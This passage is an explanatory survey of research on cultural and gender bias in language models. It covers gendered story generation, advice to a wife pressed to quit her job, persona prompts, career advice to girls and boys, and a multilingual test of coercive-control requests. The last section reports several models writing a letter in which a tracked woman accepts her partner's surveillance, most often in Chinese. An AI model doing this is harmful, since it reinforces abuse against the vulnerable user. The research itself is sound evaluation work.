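Sarvam-M did worse on the Indian scenes than Mistral, the French model it was built on. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M judged 35% of them correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral. The sample is small, so this 26-point gap amounts to only seven or eight scenes. A general loss of ability does not explain the result, because Sarvam-M was slightly ahead on American scenes, with 60% to Mistral's 56%. On 46 factual questions about Indian customs, the two models scored almost the same, at 79% and 81%.

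Asking in Hindi helped a little. The gap between Sarvam-M's similarity to the United States and its similarity to India fell from 0.11 to 0.05 when both the question and the instructions were in Hindi, and two of the small Indian models leaned towards India, by 7% and 4%. Telling Sarvam-M in English that it was an average person in India left the gap at 0.10.

None of this shows which way the models lean on gender questions. Agarwal and colleagues don't list the 94 questions, and the examples they print are about alcohol, military rule and Iran. Some of the others may well be about gender, because the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA cover it. One question in the full set is whether men make better business executives, and in a 2010 survey by Pew Research Center, 84% of Indians said men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023)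 warns that the questions may have limited validity as a test of models, since the pollsters wrote them for people.

### What the extra training contains

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weak results to training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra used software to translate English sample requests and answers into Hindi or other Indian languages. A model trained on these translations can learn to give an American's marital advice in Hindi. Much less of the training material was written by Indians, and it included about 6,000 Hindi how-to articles.

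This explanation is plausible, but two models in the study fit it less well. Aya, a global model, leaned towards the United States even though it was trained on a sizeable collection of text that people had written in many languages. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned that way. Agarwal and colleagues respond that most text on the web is Western, so a developer who trains a model from scratch still uses much the same data.

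A fairer test of the explanation would use a model whose developer chose mostly Indian text from the start. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* describes such a model, with 2 billion parameters, built for ten Indian languages and English. Agarwal and colleagues did not include it. *When Specialization Loses* (2026) put 60 Hindi questions to Sarvam-1 and to a rival system that translated each question into English, answered it with a small Chinese model, and translated the answer back. The rival scored 16.7 percentage points higher on the questions about Indian culture. But its model was more than three times as large, and a model can answer questions about a custom correctly without its advice reflecting the norm behind it.

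"Indian opinion" is also an average over groups that live by different rules. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five global models on questions about 12 local practices. One question asked whether women have more independence among Kshatriyas, a wealthy landowning caste, or Chamars, a poor caste facing heavy discrimination. The researchers count Chamars as the right answer because Chamar women earn part of the family's income. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave that answer, but GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral did not.

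In another case, a village mechanic in Uttar Pradesh wanted to marry a woman from his own village without upsetting anyone. All five models approved, although local custom forbids marriage within the village. A model could match the national average on marriage and still give this man bad advice.

### Who does which work

The second study, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), deals with gender directly. Sharif Kazemi of the World Bank led both this study and the earlier work on web languages and WVS answers. The researchers recruited 695 people through Facebook advertisements and asked them who in their country usually fills each of 22 roles. Twelve of the roles are occupations, such as engineer, secretary and cook, and ten are household roles, such as caring for elderly parents, earning money and deciding on large purchases.

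Answers ranged from −2 ("almost always done by men") to +2 ("almost always done by women"). In all four countries, respondents associated engineering with men and care of the elderly with women. They differed more about service jobs. Americans strongly associated secretarial work with women, while Indians associated it with men.

The survey by Kazemi and colleagues covers only descriptive norms. When Pew Research Center interviewed 29,999 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020, 80% agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Kazemi and colleagues asked no question of that kind. A model that matches the Kazemi survey reproduces respondents' view that earning money is mostly men's work, but it could give any answer on whether a wife should keep her job.

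The sample also has limits, with only 30 Americans alongside 205 Indians, 260 Kenyans and 200 Nigerians. People who answer a survey through Facebook tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than other people in their country, though they may resemble the people who use AI models. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, and 23% of them were women.

The researchers checked the answers against official employment figures where they could. The American answers matched closely, even with only 30 respondents (a correlation of 0.95 over the 12 occupations). The Indian answers matched well for five formal occupations, such as doctor and teacher (0.89), but not for informal ones, such as farmer and waiter (−0.01). Kazemi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to official statistics, which are known to undercount women's informal work, but the respondents could also be wrong about farm work that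 few of them see.

### Direct questions and generated stories

The researchers then tested eight models. Five were general models: GPT-5.1, Mistral Small and three versions of Meta's Llama. The other three were national models: Sarvam-M for India, UlizaLlama3 for Kenya and N-ATLaS for Nigeria. All except GPT-5.1 are fairly small open-weight models, and several were old when the study appeared in September 2026.

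When asked directly who does each task in a country, the general models ranked the roles from most male to most female in roughly the same order as local survey respondents. The correlation between a model's scores and the respondents' scores averaged 0.81 across the five models and four countries.

The prompts in the other half of the experiment did not mention gender. They asked for a script, podcast or other piece of media in which, for example, an Indian person works as a cook. GPT-4o-mini then scored each result +2 if the main character was a woman, −2 if the character was a man, and 0 if the character was not clearly either. For the same model, role and nationality, the average score was 0.72 lower in the stories than in the direct answers, a shift towards men. The correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23.

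The size of that shift depends partly on the scoring. The direct answers have five possible scores and the stories have three. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to three as well, the shift shrank to 0.54 and its statistical significance was borderline. When they used Alibaba's Qwen 3 instead of GPT-4o-mini to score the direct answers, the shift was 0.42. The shift was in the same direction in all of their checks, so its direction is better established than its size.

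Cooks show the largest change. When asked directly, the general models put the share of men among cooks at 16%, but 79% of the cooks in their stories were men. The 16% is converted from answers on the five-point scale. The Yoruba prompt for "cook" could also be read as "police officer", but this translation error can't explain the result, because only about an eighth of the stories came from the Yoruba prompt. Even if all of those were about men, leaving them out would lower the 79% only to about 76%.

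The shift towards men in the stories was not always a shift towards traditional roles. Playing with children moved from +1.31 in direct answers to −0.52 in stories, so the models wrote about many more fathers at play than their direct answers implied. Seven of the 22 roles moved towards women, including legislators, from −1.44 to −0.66, and doctors, from −0.81 to −0.33. This is partly because a role that already scores near −2 has little room to become more male. The pattern looks more like a default to male main characters than a tendency to place women at home.

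The models' direct answers averaged 44% male across the 22 roles, while their stories averaged 66%. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the higher share in stories to films and television, where about three in four characters are men. An earlier study of 232 Nigerian films found that only 18% of the female characters had paid work. A model trained on both factual text and scripts could draw on the factual text to answer a question and on the scripts to write a story. But the researchers did not inspect any training data, and they note that other studies found that models over-represent women in stories that name no country.

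### Differences between languages

The shift was strongest in Hindi and Yoruba. In the table, a score of −2 counts as 100% male and 0 as 50%.

| Country and language | Male share, direct answers | Male share, stories | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
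| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

The last four shifts are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A company that tested its model only in English would conclude that Indian users get roughly balanced stories, even though those writing in Hindi get men in about five stories out of six. All six models that wrote stories in Hindi shifted towards men, including Sarvam-M, which was built in India. Sarvam-M's overall shift, −0.26, was smaller than any general model's and was not significant.

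The male share in English stories is 51.3% for all four countries. Four separate measurements would be unlikely to match so exactly, so this is probably one average over all the English stories. If so, the table can't show whether the models write differently about Indians and Kenyans in English.

Some of the difference between languages may come from grammar and wording. The Hindi prompt for a doctor uses a masculine verb form, as Hindi normally does with its word for "person", and this could suggest a male character. That wouldn't explain the Yoruba results, because Yoruba pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she". However, the two people who checked GPT-4o-mini's gender labels read the stories in English translation, where a neutral pronoun has to become "he" or "she", so they could have missed a character who became a man only in translation.

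In Hausa the shift was about the same as in English. The Hausa prompt for a doctor asks for a story about several Nigerians, while the prompts in the other languages ask for one person. Stories without a single main character score 0, so this difference may have hidden part of a shift. The contrast between Hindi and English is probably too large for such details to explain fully, but the ranking of the languages is less certain.

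### Two national models built on Llama 3

UlizaLlama3 and N-ATLaS are both built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the models wrote stories instead of answering directly, Llama 3 moved towards men by 1.09 and N-ATLaS by 0.75, while UlizaLlama3 moved towards women by 0.26.

N-ATLaS was further trained on sample answers that software had translated into Nigerian languages and people had then checked. UlizaLlama3, from Jacaranda Health, was further trained on real conversations, mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. Kazemi and colleagues think these conversations explain why UlizaLlama3 writes about women.

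This is one pair of models, and they differ in other ways. UlizaLlama3 wrote in Swahili and had a second round of pretraining, while N-ATLaS wrote in Hausa and Yoruba. UlizaLlama3's shift is only borderline significant. Swahili is unlikely to have caused it, though, because five of the six models that wrote in Swahili moved towards men, and the exception was presumably UlizaLlama3. The result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that a small set of fine-tuning examples can quickly change a model's answers.

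UlizaLlama3 did not necessarily learn Kenyan norms. On who earns the household's money, its average went from −0.75 in direct answers, which gave the role mostly to men, to +0.28 in stories, which had more women in it. The subject of the training conversations seems to have mattered more than their country. A Kenyan model trained on conversations with farmers or football fans might have moved in the opposite direction.

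### Telling a model to balance the genders

A company using one of these models could also try to correct the stories with an instruction. When Kazemi and colleagues added a request for "diverse and balanced representation across genders" to the story prompts, GPT-5.1's correlation with the local surveys fell from +0.45 to −0.22. The correlation would be near zero if a model gave every role equal numbers of men and women. The negative correlation means that GPT-5.1 tended to put women in roles that local people associate with men, and men in roles they associate with women.

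Telling it not to default to a male protagonist had a similar effect, with a correlation of −0.09. Under both instructions, every model except UlizaLlama3 wrote about more women than the local average would imply. This is a failure only if a model should match the local survey, which is disputed.

In a third instruction, the researchers told the models to match the actual demographics of the people who do the work in the country named. This avoided the overshoot, but no model's correlation with the survey rose by more than 0.01, and one fell by 0.19. The models had ranked the roles well when asked directly, so they had much of the information this instruction called for but did not use it in their stories. The researchers did not try an unrelated instruction for comparison, so some of these changes may come from adding any sentence to the prompt.

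## Advice to a wife who is told to leave her job

The audit that Jeripity Venkata published in April 2026 tested the advice models give to someone who asks for help, which surveys and story prompts measure only indirectly. One of its ten dilemmas comes from a woman who married six months ago, after several years building a career. Her husband expects her to leave her job and look after the household, and both families support him. He says a woman who works after marriage creates tension in the family. She writes, "I do not want to give up my career," and asks what she should do.

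The wife says she wants to keep working, so a model that advises her to stop has to argue against her preference. Her request mentions no children, money problems or threats, which leaves little to weigh except what she, her husband and their families want.

### How the audit worked

In the other dilemmas, too, what a user wants conflicts with what relatives, a community or a superior expects. One user feels no connection to the person their family wants them to marry. Another is certain that a manager's decision is wrong, but colleagues advise them to stay quiet. Jeripity Venkata gave the dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini in early 2026, and the companies behind all three have since released newer models.

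Each dilemma had four versions, in English or the local language and with or without a country label. The United States got only the unlabeled English version. Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan each got the other three. That makes 28 prompts per dilemma and, with ten dilemmas and three models, 840 answers. Google Translate produced the translations, and no professional translator checked them.

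Jeripity Venkata had two model judges score each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced, and averaged their scores. The judges received the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, so they had to infer the user's question from the answer.

He then subtracted a measure of local values from each score. The gap averaged 0.76 overall, 1.85 for the wife's dilemma and about 1.8 for the arranged marriage. He bases his main claim about gender on these figures, which is that advice on marriage and women's work is far more individualist than the values of the people around the user.

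### The survey items behind the claim

Jeripity Venkata measured local values by matching each dilemma to one of five World Values Survey items. The survey's Wave 7 questionnaire confirms only one of his five labels.

| Item | His label | What the item asks | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life | Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event for work |
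| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence you have in universities | The wife's career |

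Q17 is about obedience and Q185 is about divorce. Q31 is about gender, but he used it for dilemmas unrelated to women's work.

The wrong numbers matter because Jeripity Venkata's own figures suggest that he also used the wrong data. For the wife's dilemma he gives Nigeria 2.40 and Germany 2.09, which would make Nigerians more favourable to working wives than Germans are. The figures make sense as measures of confidence in universities, which the survey codes from 1 for "a great deal" to 4 for "none at all". Counts from the World Values Survey give unweighted averages of 1.81 in China, 1.97 in Germany and 2.08 in Nigeria. His figures put the countries in the same order, at 1.59, 2.09 and 2.40, and each difference of 0.1 on the survey's scale corresponds to about 0.3 on his.

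A match in three countries could be chance, but Q31 also matches in Germany, the United States, China and Russia, and Q71 very nearly matches in Nigeria, the United States and Mexico. He almost certainly used the data for the items he numbered. The gap of 1.85 is therefore between advice to a wife and public confidence in universities.

Jeripity Venkata checked his matching by asking GPT-4o to assign each dilemma to one of the five items, and its assignments matched his on seven of the ten. That check tests whether gender roles are a sensible subject to pair with the wife's dilemma, but not whether Q75 is about gender roles.

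His scale also exaggerates the differences between countries. He says a score of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average is at the end of the survey's answer scale, which would require every respondent to give the same extreme answer. Germany scores 5.00 on Q31, but only 45.7% of German respondents in the World Values Survey strongly disagreed that men make better executives. Their average of 3.37 out of 4 would be about 4.2 under the formula he describes. He seems to have set the ends of the scale at the most extreme national averages instead, which more than doubles the distance between countries on Q31 and Q75.

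These errors also undermine his finding that the models stereotype Japanese users as group-minded. He bases it partly on how readily Japanese people accept divorce, but his figure for that, 5.00, comes from the 80.6% of Japanese respondents who told the World Values Survey that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. The finding held when he left out the three dilemmas on marriage and women's work, but five of the remaining seven dilemmas also rely on mislabelled items.

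Japan stands out because of the survey figures, while the advice to Japanese users looks ordinary. Answers in Japanese scored 3.90 without a country label and 3.63 with one, compared with 3.95 and 3.50 for answers in Mandarin.

The models may still disagree with local opinion. The gap is likely to be sizeable in India, where most adults told Pew that men should get priority when jobs are scarce, but the audit can't measure it.

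### Advice about marriage and advice about work

The judges' scores don't depend on the survey. Jeripity Venkata reports each dilemma as the gap between the judges' average score and his survey figure. Adding the survey figure back gives an average score of about 4.3 out of 5 for the wife, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.9 for the unhappy marriage. The employee who wants to challenge a manager averages about 3.1, which is close to balanced.

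One of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, also rated how strongly each answer promoted personal autonomy. Across all the dilemmas, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.64, Claude 4.62 and Gemini 4.37. The average for attention to family was much lower, at 2.77. These ratings come from a single judge, whose instructions explained the ends of the scale only for individualism and didn't define a 5 for autonomy.

The high scores also have two possible explanations. The models may treat a wife's career as her own decision, or they may support whatever the user says she wants. Both lead to the same advice in most of the dilemmas. For example, the wife wants to keep her job, and the user whose family opposes therapy feels a need for help.

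The manager dilemma is some evidence that the models don't simply agree with the user, because they advised caution even though that user was sure of having a better plan. But speaking up could end the user's career, so the models may have advised caution to protect the user's interests. They could be doing the same for the wife when they tell her to keep her job.

Reversing the dilemma would help to separate the explanations. Suppose a wife wants to stop working and her husband insists that she keep earning. If the models still advised her to keep her job, they would be applying a norm about women's work, whereas supporting her decision to stop would mean they were putting her choice first. The audit doesn't include this case or one in which the wife is undecided.

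### Naming a country or changing the language

The audit is more useful for showing how advice changes when a user names her country or writes in its language. The plain English version averaged 4.23. Each score in the table averages 30 answers, ten from each model.

| Country and language | Language only | Language and label | English and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
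| China, Mandarin | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan, Japanese | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea, Korean | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Nigeria, English | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia, Russian | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany, German | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Because the judges knew each user's country, they might have read the same advice as more collectivist when they believed it was for an Indian or a Nigerian. The Nigerian results test this, because Jeripity Venkata used English for Nigeria, which made the version without a label identical to the American one. The judges scored the answers almost the same whether they thought the user was Nigerian (4.17) or American (4.23). Adding "I am from Nigeria" then lowered the score by about 0.4, so almost all of that drop must come from a change in the advice. The Nigerian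 results can't rule out that the judges had firmer preconceptions about India.

For India, writing in Hindi lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.15, while no other language lowered it by more than 0.33 on its own. Adding the label in English instead lowered the score to 3.05. The judges considered the advice close to balanced in both cases. The earlier conclusion that the label matters more than the language therefore holds for most of these countries but hardly for India, where the two had about the same effect.

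The label lowered the Japanese score by 0.27, even though Japanese reveals the country at least as clearly as Hindi does. This counts against the explanation that the label adds little in Hindi because the language already reveals the country. Perhaps the models treat "I am from Japan" as a request to take Japanese customs into account, since a user would have little other reason to mention it. Adding "I am from Germany" in English raised the score to 4.40, so a label doesn't always make advice more collectivist.

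These averages cover all ten dilemmas, and Jeripity Venkata does not report results for the wife's dilemma by language. A wife in Delhi who writes in English and names no country gets the same advice as an American. If she adds that she is from India, the advice will probably give her family more weight, but how much more is unknown. She may mention India only to tell the model which country's divorce law or job market applies to her.

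On some subjects, the language of a question can by itself change a model's answer. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 standard questionnaires on the stigma of mental illness. Both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English. A wife whose family thinks therapy is shameful might get less support if she asks in Chinese, though a questionnaire score is only weak evidence of that.

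### Answering in Korean or posing as a Korean speaker

A company could also try to adapt its advice to Korean users with a persona prompt in English, instead of having the model write in Korean. Won and Hu found in August 2026 that such personas change the advice, and they measured by how much. They took 600 forum questions in equal numbers from discussions of work, friends, relationships and family. They gave these questions to models from three American companies (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and three of Google's Gemma 4 models) and to two Chinese Qwen3.6 models.

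The models chose among confrontation, withdrawal and a softer course that Won and Hu call redirection. The wife would confront her husband by telling him that she was keeping her job. Redirection could mean asking a relative to mediate or proposing shorter hours, which would open her job to negotiation.

In English, the models chose confrontation for 34.1% of the questions. In the 12 other languages, that share fell to 28.8%, while redirection rose from 52.0% to 57.6%. With a native-speaker persona in English, confrontation fell only to 32.3%, about a third of the drop that came from changing the language. Withdrawal stayed near 14% throughout.

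To check the result, Won and Hu reworded the persona and repeated the test on 100 questions with two models. They again found confrontation more common than in the native-language answers. They also repeated the analysis using only the translations closest to the original English. The difference was in the same direction in all 12 languages, so poor translation is unlikely to explain it.

This seems to conflict with the audit, in which adding a country label to an English prompt usually changed the advice more than the user's language did. But the label describes the person asking for advice, while the persona describes the one giving it. A model might take a Korean user's family into account, yet keep its own manner when told to play a Korean. The two studies also measured different things. The wife could confront her husband about her job or withdraw from the argument and keep working anyway,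 and both would count as individualist.

A shift of five percentage points is also modest, and most of the choices would have been the same in English. Won and Hu do not separate the questions by the sex of the person asking, so the result doesn't show whether a wife and a husband with the same complaint would get the same advice.

### Advice to girls and boys about careers

Advice can also affect a woman's work long before she marries, when she chooses what to study. Dai, Ma and Wu (2026), in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, tested whether six leading models advise girls and boys differently at that stage. *Acta Psychologica Sinica* received the paper in May 2025, so the models probably date from that spring or earlier.

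The researchers first tested for the stereotype that women are more empathetic than men. They wrote 12 one-sentence descriptions of characters, such as one who gets upset when someone else cries, and asked whether each character was more likely a man or a woman. The models chose "woman" more often than human participants did, by roughly 22 to 50 percentage points depending on the language and the kind of empathy. In a second experiment, the models chose "woman" less often in Chinese than in English. The difference ranged from about 5 to 40 points and was larger when the prompt included a male identity.

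The next prompts, from an uncertain high school student, asked the model for advice. One asked it to rank 16 university subjects, and another 16 careers. Half of the options on each list required a lot of empathy, such as nursing, psychology and primary school teaching. The other half required less, such as physics, accountancy and mining engineering. The student was male, female or of unstated gender.

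The table shows, in log-odds, how far the models favoured the high-empathy options. A positive number means that they ranked those options higher than the others, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a higher ranking by about 2.7. The numbers combine the coefficients that Dai and colleagues published. This assumes that the baselines are English and the student of unstated gender, as the labels in their tables suggest.

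| List and prompt language | Gender unstated | Girl | Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, English | +2.66 | +3.12 | +0.35 |
| Subjects, Chinese | +0.75 | +2.61 | −0.60 |
| Careers, English | +1.67 | +2.69 | −0.95 |
| Careers, Chinese | +0.72 | +2.45 | −0.75 |

In English, the models strongly recommended high-empathy subjects when the student's gender was not given. Specifying that the student was a girl changed this advice by only 0.46, while specifying a boy changed it by −2.31. In Chinese, the models had a weaker initial preference, and their advice moved 1.86 towards high-empathy subjects for girls and 1.35 away from them for boys. Career advice showed the same pattern less strongly.

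The difference between the advice given to girls and to boys was about the same size in both languages. It was somewhat larger in Chinese for subjects (3.21 against 2.77) and somewhat larger in English for careers (3.64 against 3.20). The models stereotyped more strongly in English when they guessed a character's gender, but their advice was not consistently more unequal in English. Someone who ran only the stereotype test could have wrongly concluded that Chinese-speaking girls would get more even-handed career advice.

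High-empathy work isn't always the worse choice, since that half of the careers list includes doctors and the other half includes construction workers. The students also told the model nothing about themselves except their gender. A girl who said she loved physics might get the same answer as a boy who did, but Dai and colleagues did not test that.

### What the tests leave out

A model's answer to a survey question about whether children suffer when their mother works doesn't show what it will suggest to a particular mother. To give advice, a model also has to combine several norms. The models in Jeripity Venkata's audit supported a wife against her husband far more readily than an employee against a manager. A single score for individualism would hide that difference, as would a questionnaire that covered only marriage or only work.

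All three studies rely on researchers or other models to interpret the advice, and no woman in the wife's position rated it. Jeripity Venkata recommends having native speakers score a sample, and Won and Hu want people from the relevant cultures to do the same. These raters could judge whether the advice sounds Indian or Korean, but only the woman who received it could say whether it helped, probably some months later.

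The audit also can't show whether a model's country of origin matters, because it tested only American models. Won and Hu included two Chinese models but pooled them with the others in their main results, and Dai and colleagues' published regressions do not separate models by country. A next step would be to give the wife's request to DeepSeek, Qwen and Sarvam-M in Chinese, Hindi and English. With about 30 answers from each model in each language, a researcher could see whether a model built in India or China is more likely than Claude to tell her to stay at home.

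## A request for help with a controlling partner, in nine languages

The wife whose husband wanted her to leave her job told the models that she disagreed with him. But a woman whose partner controls her may have come to believe that he is right, and a model that supports whatever she asks for may then help him. In August 2026, Lyu Chang, Sònia Estradé Albiol and Núria Vergés Bosch published a test in which a woman whose partner tracks her phone asks for help writing him a letter that takes the blame and accepts the tracking. Whether a model wrote the letter depended heavily on the language she used.

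Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one partner dominates the other through monitoring, isolation, rules and fear, with or without physical violence. The sociologist Evan Stark, whose 2007 book did much to spread the term, called it a "liberty crime". Coercive control has been an offence in England and Wales since 2015. According to the UK Government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the behaviour must be repeated or continuous and must have a serious effect on the victim, such as fear of violence or distress that disrupts daily life. The guidance lists location tracking and demands for passwords among its examples. According to the guidance, victims may not recognise the behaviour as abuse, and this kind of control is a known risk factor for domestic homicide.

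Views on tracking differ even within a mostly English-speaking country. In a survey of 2,046 Australian adults, reported by the country's eSafety Commissioner in *Track, harass, repeat* (2025), 13.6% thought it reasonable for a partner to expect to track them whenever the partner wanted. The share was 21.9% among people who spoke another language at home and 10.9% among the rest.

Women already take these problems to AI models. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues collected 385 questions from survivors about abuse through phones and other devices. Experts then assessed how four models answered such questions. One was Ruth, a chatbot that the National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends. Chang and colleagues note that most audits of this kind have used only one language, usually English.

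### The letter and the two scores

The woman's request had eight versions, in which her partner tracked her out of affection, for her own good, out of jealousy, or because an earlier partner had betrayed him, and was either mildly or severely distressed. Chang and colleagues gave each version to each model seven times in each of nine languages (English, French, Spanish, Catalan, Russian, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese). This produced 56 answers per model in each language and 3,528 in all.

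The researchers scored each answer on whether the model declined to write the letter and whether it recognised the situation. Recognition meant naming the partner's behaviour as control, countering the woman's self-blame and affirming her right to decide for herself. Language models helped with the scoring, and the researchers checked all of it against human coding.

A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. It can decline the request in one sentence and leave the woman thinking she has broken one of the app's rules. It can also explain at length that tracking is a form of control and then write the letter anyway. One of the seven models declined almost every time but hardly ever recognised the control, and another did the reverse. A single combined score would have made these two models look alike.

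### Which languages had the most refusals

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined the request in every language. Claude Haiku is also strict about other harmful requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored responses from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Claude Haiku averaged 0.89, DeepSeek V3.2 0.52 and Mistral Large 0.17. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, but only because a filter blocked every request before it reached the model. Chang and colleagues saw only the finished answers, so they could not tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from the software around it.

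The other five models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Mistral, Meta and Google. Their results varied a great deal by language.

| Language | Share of requests that the five models declined |
|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% |
| English, French, Spanish, Catalan and Russian (average) | 57% |
| Arabic and Hindi (average) | about 44% |
| Chinese | 20% |

DeepSeek declined in 84% of cases in English and 2% in Chinese (one answer out of 56). Qwen declined in 96% of cases in English and 25% in Chinese. Both declined least often in Chinese, and the French model, Mistral, declined least often in Spanish and French. English was among the better languages for all four models from American companies. Chang and colleagues call this pattern a home-language effect, meaning that some models protect a user least in their developer's main language.

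Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, did worst in their home country's language. Mistral, a French model, did worst in Spanish. If the five models wrote the letter in Chinese 20% of the time on average, and DeepSeek and Qwen did so 2% and 25% of the time, the models from Mistral, Meta and Google must have averaged about 24%, close to Qwen's rate.

So a model's origin can't fully explain the low Chinese figure. Something about Chinese, or about this request in Chinese, seems to affect models from several countries, and DeepSeek does even worse than the others. A better measure of the home-language effect would compare each model with the others in the same language. By that measure, Qwen's results are typical in Chinese and unusually good in English.

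### The amount of text, and the culture around a language

The models were not consistently safer in languages with more training text, though researchers usually expect this because a model has had more chances to learn those languages. Chinese has more text than any of the other languages except English, but it came last. Catalan has far less text than Spanish, yet the models declined more often in Catalan and named the control at least as often, whatever the partner's motive.

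Chang and colleagues paired Catalan with Spanish because the two share a region and its institutions. This is only partly true of the training text, since most Spanish speakers live in Latin America and much of the Spanish text presumably comes from there. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that more training text in a language means more protection.

The amount of text may matter more in languages that have very little of it, and Catalan is not one of them. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested whether models answer children safely. It found that the weaker models scored much lower in Urdu than in English, with a smaller drop in Hindi, and that many models' Mandarin scores were close to their English ones. The Mandarin result also suggests that models are not generally unsafe in Chinese.

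At first sight, a split between Western and other cultures seems to fit the results better. Chang and colleagues describe the cultures around Arabic, Hindi and Chinese as the ones documented as most tolerant of control by a partner. The five models declined 36% of the time in these three languages and 57% of the time in the five European ones, and every model declined less often in the first group. Recognition scores were also lowest in these three languages.

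Hebrew is the exception. It had the most refusals of all nine languages, while Arabic had some of the weakest protection. The two languages belong to the same family, are spoken in the same region, and mark gender heavily in their grammar, so a model that inferred a user's culture from such features would treat them alike. When the partner acted out of affection, the models pointed out the control as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, but in Arabic they were less likely to then counter the woman's self-blame or decline to write the letter.

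This pair rules out an explanation based on region or grammar. It is weaker evidence against a cultural explanation, because neighbouring societies can differ considerably in how they regard a husband's authority. To test the cultural explanation, a researcher would need to find out what Hebrew and Arabic speakers think about tracking a partner and check whether refusals rise and fall with those opinions.

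Chang and colleagues suggest instead that answers in Hebrew are protective because safety training in English carries over to it. Hebrew has about nine million speakers and a fairly uniform written language, so a model may process it much as it does English. Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, and its formal written language differs from everyday speech, so a model might process it more separately and need safety training in Arabic itself. For Catalan, they point to an organised feminist movement and laws against gender violence, which may have produced a lot of text about control and consent. These are guesses about training data that they did not examine.

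### The partner's excuse

A woman with a controlling partner is likely to repeat his explanation when she asks for help, since she may believe it. In Hindi, the explanation made a large difference to how often the five models recognised the control. When the partner said he tracked her out of affection, they named it as control in 53% of answers. The figure was 83% when he said it was for her own good, and more than forty points lower than that when he said it was because an earlier partner had betrayed him.

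The models recognised control most readily when the man claimed to be protecting the woman, and less readily when he was loving or hurt. Chang and colleagues think the story of an earlier betrayal lowers recognition by shifting attention from the woman's freedom to the man's suffering. In Arabic, too, recognition was lowest with this motive. In Catalan, French and Hebrew it was lowest with affection. No motive reliably changed recognition in English, Catalan or Russian, and in Russian it was high throughout, although Russia decriminalised some forms of domestic violence in 2017.

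Each of the Hindi percentages is based on about 70 answers from five models, and one model's seven answers to the same request are not independent. A test of whether the effect of motives differs across languages gave a p-value of 0.033, so differences this large would turn up about one time in thirty if there were no real difference. The evidence supports the general finding reasonably well, but it doesn't support a precise ranking of the languages.

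The Hindi result has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Chang and colleagues think the models may have absorbed the excuses a culture tends to accept, and they cite research in which people in India and the Arab countries read possessive behaviour as devotion. Alternatively, the models may have learned only which words tend to appear together. If Hindi writing about protecting a woman often mentions restricting her, a request about protection will bring up the idea of control, while one about love will not. The models would then be reproducing a pattern of wording without having absorbed any norm about what a husband may do.

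Severe distress in the partner had a more uniform effect, making the models more careful in all nine languages. Overall, the five models named the control 73% of the time, up from 65%, and refused 56% of the time, up from 48%.

### Why a model might give way in its developer's language

Chang and colleagues offer two explanations for the home-language effect. A model may reflect the norms in its home-language training text, so one trained on a lot of Chinese may have learned that a woman should placate her partner. Or its developer may have done less safety training in that language than American companies do in English. They say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

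Some of their results support thinner safety training as the explanation, at least for Qwen. In Chinese, Qwen still named the control about as often as before, but wrote the letter anyway. If it had learned from Chinese text that tracking a partner is normal, it should have stopped calling it control. It lacked the refusal, which developers usually add in post-training. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because in Chinese it recognised the control less often and also declined less often.

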